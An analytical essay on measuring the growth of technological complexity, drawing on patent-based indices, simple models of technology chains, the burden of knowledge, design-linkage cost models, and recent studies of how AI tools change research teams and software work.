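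Even if the whole rise is real, it has no meaningful percentage growth rate, because structural diversity is a logarithm with an arbitrary zero point. The ring in the example has a negative score. If structural diversity rose linearly, the network diversity score it is calculated from would fall exponentially. We therefore cannot tell from this series whether complexity grows linearly or exponentially.

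It is also unclear whether the rise has slowed. In the 2017 study, which used a slightly different formula, median complexity peaked in 2004 and was 7.3% lower by 2013, but Broekel suspected that the database was still missing recent patents.

The reasoning may also be circular. Broekel judged measures of complexity partly by whether they rise over time, on the grounds that most experts agree complexity does, so a measure that passes this test isn't independent proof of the rise. However, Emmert-Streib and Dehmer developed their score on artificial networks, so nothing guaranteed that it would rise when Broekel applied it to patents.

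Some researchers doubt that the experts' agreement rests on much evidence. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, argued that there was too little credible evidence to say whether technologies become more complex over the generations. The few available datasets were unrepresentative, and some showed no increase. Broekel's later study covers far more technologies, but only 36 years.

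### Where the measures disagree

When Broekel applied the measures to the same European patents, structural diversity correlated only weakly with Fleming and Sorenson's measure (0.15) and negatively with the regional versions of the method of reflections (−0.43 and −0.47). Technologies that rank as complex by structural diversity therefore tend to rank as simple by those regional versions.

Fleming and Sorenson's measure of complexity also rose over time, which gives some independent support to the upward trend. But in the 2019 study, older technologies scored higher on it, the opposite of Broekel's result. One regional version of the method of reflections fell to about a quarter of its maximum by 1993 and was back at the maximum four years later, which no plausible change in technology would explain.

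The results of the method of reflections depend heavily on the data. *Technological Complexity Based on Japanese Patent Data* (Karashima and Inoue, 2025) applied the method to 1,938 companies instead of cities, using patents from fiscal years 1981 to 2010. Chemistry and pharmaceuticals mostly ranked high and electrical engineering low, whereas computing and electronics had ranked highest in the United States.

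The difference may reflect the method more than Japan itself. Fields with more companies tended to get higher complexity scores (correlation 0.594). This contradicts the premise that complex technologies are rare, although Karashima and Inoue interpret it as support. Electrical engineering was rare in their data, but the companies working in it were specialised. The method is based on the assumption that complex technologies come from diversified companies. If rarity had decided the ranking, electrical engineering would have ranked much higher. The study ranks fields over the whole period and some shorter ones, but it doesn't measure how fast overall complexity grew.

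### The long American record

*The long-term evolution of technological complexity and its relationship with economic growth* (Broekel and Klarl, 2024) uses patents to study more than 170 years of American history. It compares complexity and economic growth with partial wavelet analysis, which adjusts for other influences and shows when two series rise and fall together and how long those cycles are.

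Neither patented innovation nor technological complexity drove economic growth for most of that time, but both have contributed significantly since the computing and communications boom began in the 1990s. GDP is therefore a poor guide to complexity in earlier periods, and the fast economic growth of the 1950s and 1960s does not show that complexity was rising unusually fast. The link since the 1990s is also hard to interpret, because cheaper computers could have raised both complexity and GDP.

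*A History of Collaboration in U.S. Invention* (Van der Wouden, 2020) identified the inventors on more than 3 million American patents from 1836 to 1975 and found that collaboration began to increase in the 1940s. Inventors also collaborated more on more complex patents. If complexity forces inventors to work together, then complexity may have started rising faster around the 1940s.

But the organisation of research was also changing. Companies had built their own laboratories, and in 1933 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer owns an employee's invention if it hired the employee to invent. Teams could have grown for these reasons even if technologies had not become more complex. Van der Wouden also says there is surprisingly little evidence on how knowledge complexity has grown.

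### A doubling time based on papers and patents

Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, estimate that the functional complexity of human civilisation doubles every 15 to 25 years. They define a function as a repeatable sequence of actions that meets a need. Their definition of complexity, like Modis's, covers society as a whole, so it is much broader than one limited to individual technologies.

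They reject computer chips as a guide because a single fast-moving technology doesn't represent a whole civilisation. Instead they use two broader counts, scientific publications and patents. Publications doubled every 15 years from 1900 to 1960, according to Price, and patents double about every 25 years. Over fifty years, complexity would grow tenfold at the first rate (4.7% a year) and fourfold at the second (2.8% a year).

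Both counts measure output rather than complexity. A thousand patents on hinges raise the total as much as a thousand on jet engines. The paper count has also become a less reliable guide to complexity since LLMs made papers easier to write. arXiv's monthly submissions doubled in about two years, but few people would believe that civilisation's functional complexity also doubled, since the extra papers may contain few new functions.

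The number of papers was a doubtful guide even before LLMs, because the variety of phrases in paper titles grew only linearly. If functional complexity depends on how many different things people know how to do, it may have grown more like the variety of phrases than the number of papers.

Sharov and Gordon expect the doubling time to stay at about 20 years, partly because the complexity of genomes doubled at a fairly steady rate for billions of years. Their own figures don't support this very well. The doubling time was about 376 million years for genomes, 3 million years for the brains of human ancestors and 825 years for the number of Chinese characters. They attribute the acceleration to new ways of processing information, such as language and writing. AI could be another, so it isn't safe to assume the doubling time will stay constant.

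### Software, changing codes and missing years

Patents miss much of software, where complexity has probably grown fastest. European law excludes computer programs "as such" from patents, though it allows many inventions that use software. Companies also keep a lot of code secret or publish it without a patent. The growth of Windows to 40 million lines would therefore barely show up in Broekel's data. Counting lines wouldn't solve the problem, because Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools multiply lines of code far more than finished releases.

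Classification systems cause a different problem. Broekel's 2017 study used a system with about 71,000 codes, and the 2019 study used one with more than 230,000. When a patent office splits one code into three, the network gains components even though no technology has changed. Offices often apply new codes to old patents, which reduces the problem, but the codes still reflect how finely examiners divide each field.

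The available data also largely miss the years of widespread LLM use:

| Study | Patents | Years |
|---|---|---|
| van der Wouden | American | 1836–1975 |
| Balland and Rigby | American | 1975–2010 |
| Karashima and Inoue | Japanese | 1981–2010 |
| Broekel (2019) | European | 1980–2015 |

Broekel and Klarl first released their paper in September 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT was released. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so the paper's data can contain very few inventions made with ChatGPT's help. Broekel's 2019 study used a 2018 database and stopped at 2015 because data for the latest years were incomplete. With the same three-year margin, a researcher could calculate structural diversity for 2023 now, but would have to wait until 2028 to calculate it for 2025.

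By then, LLMs may have made patent applications easier to write too. More applications, or applications that cover more codes, could raise structural diversity even if the inventions were no more complex. To control for this, researchers could draw the same number of patents from each technology every year, use one fixed set of codes, and compare only patents with the same number of codes. If complexity still rose faster after 2023 than before, the extra applications and codes would not explain it.

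## How the pace of knowledge changes the pace of complexity

Patent data won't show the effect of AI on complexity for several years. Until then, a simple model can only illustrate how faster growth in knowledge might change complexity.

Suppose each new technology builds on one existing technology, picked at random. Following these links backwards gives a chain of predecessors, which might run from the smartphone to the mobile phone, the two-way radio and the first radio. A new technology's chain is one step longer than that of the technology it builds on. Adding one technology to a stock of $N$ therefore raises the average chain length by about $1/N$, and these small increases add up to

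$$\text{average chain length} \approx \ln N - 0.42$$

With 1,000 technologies the average chain has 6.5 steps, and with a million it has 13.4. Each doubling adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 steps, however many technologies there already are. Exponential growth therefore lengthens chains at a constant pace:

| Doubling time of the stock | Steps added per year | Time to add one step |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.046 | 22 years |
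| 2 years | 0.35 | 2.9 years |

Price's doubling time for journals is fifteen years, while the doubling time for arXiv's monthly submissions since 2024 is roughly two years. But the model depends on the total stock, and arXiv's total is growing by only about 16% a year. If technologies multiplied at that rate, chains would gain a step about every seven years.

Under linear growth, chains lengthen more and more slowly. If there are 1,000 technologies and people add 50 a year, chains take 34 years to gain one step and another 93 to gain a second. Under logistic growth, chains stop lengthening once the number of technologies reaches its ceiling.

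Technological complexity can keep growing even when the number of technologies in use does not, as long as new ones keep replacing old ones. If people abandoned a random 5% of technologies each year and replaced them with new ones built on the rest, the total would stay the same. But the average chain of technologies built on one another would still grow by about 0.05 steps a year, as it would if the number of technologies grew by 5% a year.

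Most technologies combine several earlier ones. If each combines two and we measure the length of its longest chain, that length still grows with the logarithm of $N$, but eventually about 4.3 times as fast. The comparison between exponential, linear and logistic growth stays the same.

A technology can depend on a long chain of earlier ones and still be simple. A steel needle depends on mining, smelting and machine tools, yet it has one part. But intricate designs seem to need simpler ones first. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes a simulation by Arthur and Polak in which circuits evolved from simple logic gates, and the most complex circuits appeared only after ones of intermediate complexity. The combination model of Steel and colleagues likewise links a larger number of items to more complex items.

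### If inventors favour recent technologies

Inventors probably build on recent technologies more often than on old ones. The effect depends on what "recent" means:

- **The newest half of all technologies:** Each doubling adds 2.3 steps instead of 0.69. Exponential growth still gives a constant pace.
- **The newest 10,000 technologies:** Each link goes back 5,000 technologies on average, so chains gain a step for every 5,000 new ones. Linear growth then gives a constant pace, and exponential growth lengthens chains exponentially.
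- **Technologies that are ten years old on average:** Chains gain one step a decade, however fast the number of technologies grows.

The ageing model of Solé and colleagues resembles the second case. With their example values, an inventor builds on work that is, on average, about 500,000 inventions old. At the 2019 rate of 390,000 American patents a year, that would add a step to the chain every 1.3 years. The number of inventions in their model ends up growing linearly, but the chains would keep getting longer without slowing down.

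We therefore can't infer the pace of complexity from the number of technologies alone. Patent citations could help, because they show whether the typical gap between an invention and the earlier inventions it cites stays constant when measured in years or in number of inventions.

### The burden of knowledge

Longer chains may also make research harder. Benjamin Jones (2008) points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that researchers must learn what others have discovered before they can build on it, and that this gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

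Inventors can respond by studying longer, or by learning a narrower field and working with others. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin to do it.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005), models knowledge as a circle and has each inventor learn one arc of it. If the amount of knowledge doubles and people study no more, each inventor covers half as much of the circle. If an idea is equally likely to need any share of the circle, it takes an average of 1.5 inventors when each covers half the circle and 2.5 when each covers a quarter.

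Jones looked for these effects in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at which inventors got their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents.

Jones also estimated how much knowledge lies behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. In fields with larger citation trees, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but people made their first invention at about the same age in every field. He argues that this is because a field requiring more years of study for the same income would lose recruits, so inventors in difficult fields specialise more instead of studying longer.

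The evidence on teams is strong, because teams grew in all 36 categories of technology that Jones examined. Cheaper communication could also have made teams larger, but it doesn't easily explain why lone inventors changed fields less often. The evidence on age is weaker. Jones found birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up on a public website, and those inventors were not a random sample.

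Teams have kept growing at about the same pace. *The Team-Based Reality of Modern Innovation* (Crouch, 2024) reports an average of 3.2 inventors per American patent in 2024, up from 1.7 in 1976, or growth of 1.3% a year. In the talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones describes a related trend. Researchers who move further from their previous subjects tend to produce less influential work, and this "pivot penalty" was larger in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

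The burden can also fall. In the 2005 version, Jones allows for new ideas that replace or simplify old ones, so that people need to learn less even as technology improves.

### Why tightly linked designs improve slowly

Complexity can slow improvement even when everyone involved has the necessary training. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of parts, each with a cost. Improvement works by trial and error:

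1. Pick a part at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that part and every part that depends on it.
3. Keep the changes if those parts now cost less in total. Otherwise, undo them.

If every change affects $d$ parts, including the one picked, the cost $c$ after many attempts $t$ follows

$$c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With $\gamma = 1$, the results are:

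| Parts affected by each change | Cost after the number of attempts doubles | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of before | 2-fold |
| 3 | 79% | 8-fold |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024-fold |

Designs improve more slowly when their parts are linked, because a change that helps one part often harms another. Suppose every part costs a tenth of its maximum. A random change to an independent part then has a 10% chance of lowering its cost. If the change affects three parts, the chance of lowering their combined cost is 0.45%.

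The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of parts. A machine with 1,000 loosely connected parts eventually improves at the same percentage rate as one with ten, though it takes longer to reach that rate. Links between parts, however, lower the long-run rate itself.

In real designs, some parts have more links than others. Each part improves mainly through the easiest change that affects it, and the part that improves most slowly limits the whole technology. If one part improves much more slowly than the rest, the total cost stays nearly flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. Engineers can therefore speed up improvement by removing a few links around that part.

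In many industries, costs fall by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which matches the model if $\gamma d = 3$. This is weak support because a cost curve alone can't separate how hard each part is to improve from the number of links. A better test would compare many technologies whose links engineers have mapped. The model also leaves out scientific understanding, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* notes. An engineer who knows why a design works can avoid many of the failures of random search.

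*Innovation Complexity Tradeoff* (2025) describes another problem with having many parts. Complex goods, such as Swiss watches, need many precisely made inputs, and each extra input raises the chance that one is flawed. If each of 100 inputs has a 99% chance of being sound, only 37% of finished products will work, so a manufacturer uses about 273 inputs for every working product. Building and testing ten modules of ten inputs each cuts that to about 111. The paper concludes that such modularisation matters as much for long-run growth as more innovation does.

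Complexity also affects how soon new components become useful. In *How much can we influence the rate of innovation*, Fink and Reeves studied products built from components in language, food, mixed drinks and technology, and found that the complexity of a field's products partly determines its rate of innovation. An inventor with a random half of a field's components can make about 25% of the products that need two components, but only 0.1% of those that need ten. With 60% of the components, the shares rise to 36% and 0.6%. Fields with complex products can therefore progress slowly at first and then speed up.

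### Falling returns to innovation

*Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter, 2010) used American patents to test whether innovation will remain as productive as it has been, and concluded that optimism about this may be unwarranted. Tainter argues that people solve the easier problems first and that each later solution takes more effort. In *The End of Invention?*, Gilbert reports that he and his colleagues examined three million patents and found larger teams and far fewer patents per inventor since the mid-1970s.

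These two findings overlap. If 100 inventors who each produced one patent a year start working in pairs, and each pair produces one patent a year, patents per inventor fall by half. If the joint patents are twice as valuable, the total value is unchanged. The decline in patents per inventor is therefore weaker evidence of falling returns than the measures of chips, crops and drugs that Bloom and colleagues used. It also doesn't show that complexity is the cause.

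*Technological Complexity and Economic Growth* (Pintea and Thompson, 2007) offers a reason why more education and research have not made incomes grow faster. Firms can improve a technology through formal research or learn to use it better through everyday production. When technologies become more complex, workers learn less on the job, so firms do more research and hire more skilled people. Higher pay for skills then encourages more education. In the model, research and education rise while income growth falls.

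An earlier version, *Technological Complexity, R&D and Education* (Thompson and Pintea, 2005), had the same mechanism but a constant growth rate, so the slowdown depends on how they set up the model. Thompson and Pintea's model does not imply the sharp fall in growth that Charles Jones warned in 2002 could happen once research and education stop expanding.

Their explanation fits several trends at once, but the pay for skills could also have risen for other reasons, such as computers that mainly help skilled workers. Broekel and Klarl's finding that complexity has contributed to American growth since the 1990s seems to conflict with their explanation. Both could be right if complex technologies are more productive but harder to learn.

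### Can AI carry the burden of knowledge?

Jones argues in his 2026 talk that AI might escape the burden because it can draw on far more fields than any person. If so, small teams should be able to do work that once needed many specialists, and researchers should find it easier to change fields. Studies of scientific papers give some support for both predictions.

*Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 144,930 papers by two or more authors. Papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing had smaller teams and authors who were earlier in their careers, although the evidence on team size was weaker in Nature journals. Younger researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools, so this doesn't show that AI replaced experience or co-authors.

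In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, compared with 30.4% in 2022. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 share would have been about 29%. The wider shift across fields remained after they accounted for scientists publishing more papers.

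Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing were already more likely to cross fields before 2023, but the gap widened afterwards. The range of fields they worked in was also less closely tied to the range of their collaborators' fields, as one would expect if AI supplied some of the expertise they lacked. Still, scientists in general began working with people from more fields, so AI has not simply replaced collaborators.

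People became more specialised within teams. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) studied statements of who did what on 117,211 PLOS ONE papers. After adjusting for team size and other differences, they found that the share of authors who contributed to the ideas was 2.6 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022, and the share who contributed to the writing was 2.7 points lower. Each author also took part in slightly fewer kinds of task, by 0.08 out of about three.

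This suggests that AI helps people do their own jobs with less help from colleagues, not that one person now does everyone's job. The changes are small and appeared mainly in new teams. They are also measured against the trend from 2018 to 2021, which includes two pandemic years.

A stronger test would be whether the pivot penalty has shrunk since 2023. AI can help people publish in a new field just by making the writing easier, but if it gives them real expertise, their work there should also become more influential.

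AI could also leave out knowledge that people need. In a theoretical model by Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, AI condenses existing knowledge for people to recombine. This saves effort but may filter out details that later prove valuable. In the model, AI helps when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but faster AI progress can slow innovation at levels in between. The paper doesn't establish which of these conditions applies to real research.

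### Half a million lines in eleven days

Software gives the clearest evidence that AI can manage complex systems. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the translation in 11 days.

Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour would take 1,070 hours, and 11 days have only 264. The engineer must have relied on automatic checks and on Claude for much of the work. A port is also easier to check than a new design, because the old program shows what the new one should do. The port is therefore strong evidence that AI can translate an intricate design from one programming language to another, but weaker evidence that it can create a good design.

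The same ability could let systems grow beyond what people understand. The figures from Demirer and colleagues imply about 13 times as much code per release with AI tools, though more code need not mean more links between parts. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clearer example of work outpacing understanding, because mathematicians have yet to fully understand it.

AI might also simplify designs. Engineers often patch an old system because rebuilding it would take too long. If AI shortens a rebuild to days, they can remove unnecessary links between parts. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the number of attempts must grow 16-fold to halve the cost when each change affects four parts, but only 8-fold when it affects three. The security proofs that Claude wrote for software libraries could help too, because programmers can rely on a proved property without checking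 the code behind it.

These examples don't show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers could count the links between parts in similar programs before and after teams adopt AI. They could also ask engineers to predict what a small change will break. If the links multiply and the predictions get worse, AI is adding complexity that people don't understand.

### What each view predicts

If the number of technologies grows in proportion to knowledge, the chain model gives a different forecast for each growth curve. The table uses the stock from the beginning of the report, which starts at 100 and initially grows by 5% a year:

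| Growth of the stock | Steps added in years 0–50 | Steps added in years 50–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Exponential | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 3 by year 19, then infinite in year 20 | – |

On the steady view, complexity rises more and more slowly, however fast papers multiply. But if inventors mostly build on a fixed number of recent technologies, complexity rises at a constant pace. The burden of knowledge would also grow slowly, giving education and better-organised designs time to keep up.

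The accelerating view predicts that complexity will rise at an increasing rate. Even a one-time drop in the doubling time of the stock of knowledge, from 15 years to 2, would make chains lengthen 7.5 times as fast. If the rise in the age at first invention sped up by the same factor, that age would increase by about five years per decade, which could not go on for long. This view therefore depends on AI handling much of the knowledge that inventors would otherwise have to learn, or on people specialising far more narrowly.

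Complex designs improve more slowly, but this would be less of an obstacle if people can test changes as fast as AI proposes them. With $\gamma d = 3$, halving a technology's cost takes three doublings of the total number of attempts. That takes 45 years if attempts double every 15 years, and 6 years if they double every 2. Greater complexity would cancel that gain only if it raised $\gamma d$ to 22.5.

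If the number of technologies stops growing, complexity stops rising too, unless new technologies keep replacing old ones. If only the number added each year levels off, as in Dolgonosov's model of knowledge, the total grows linearly and complexity follows the steady view. None of these curves produces the decline that Modis predicts. Complexity would fall only if people simplified technologies, or abandoned the most complex ones, faster than they built new ones on top of them.
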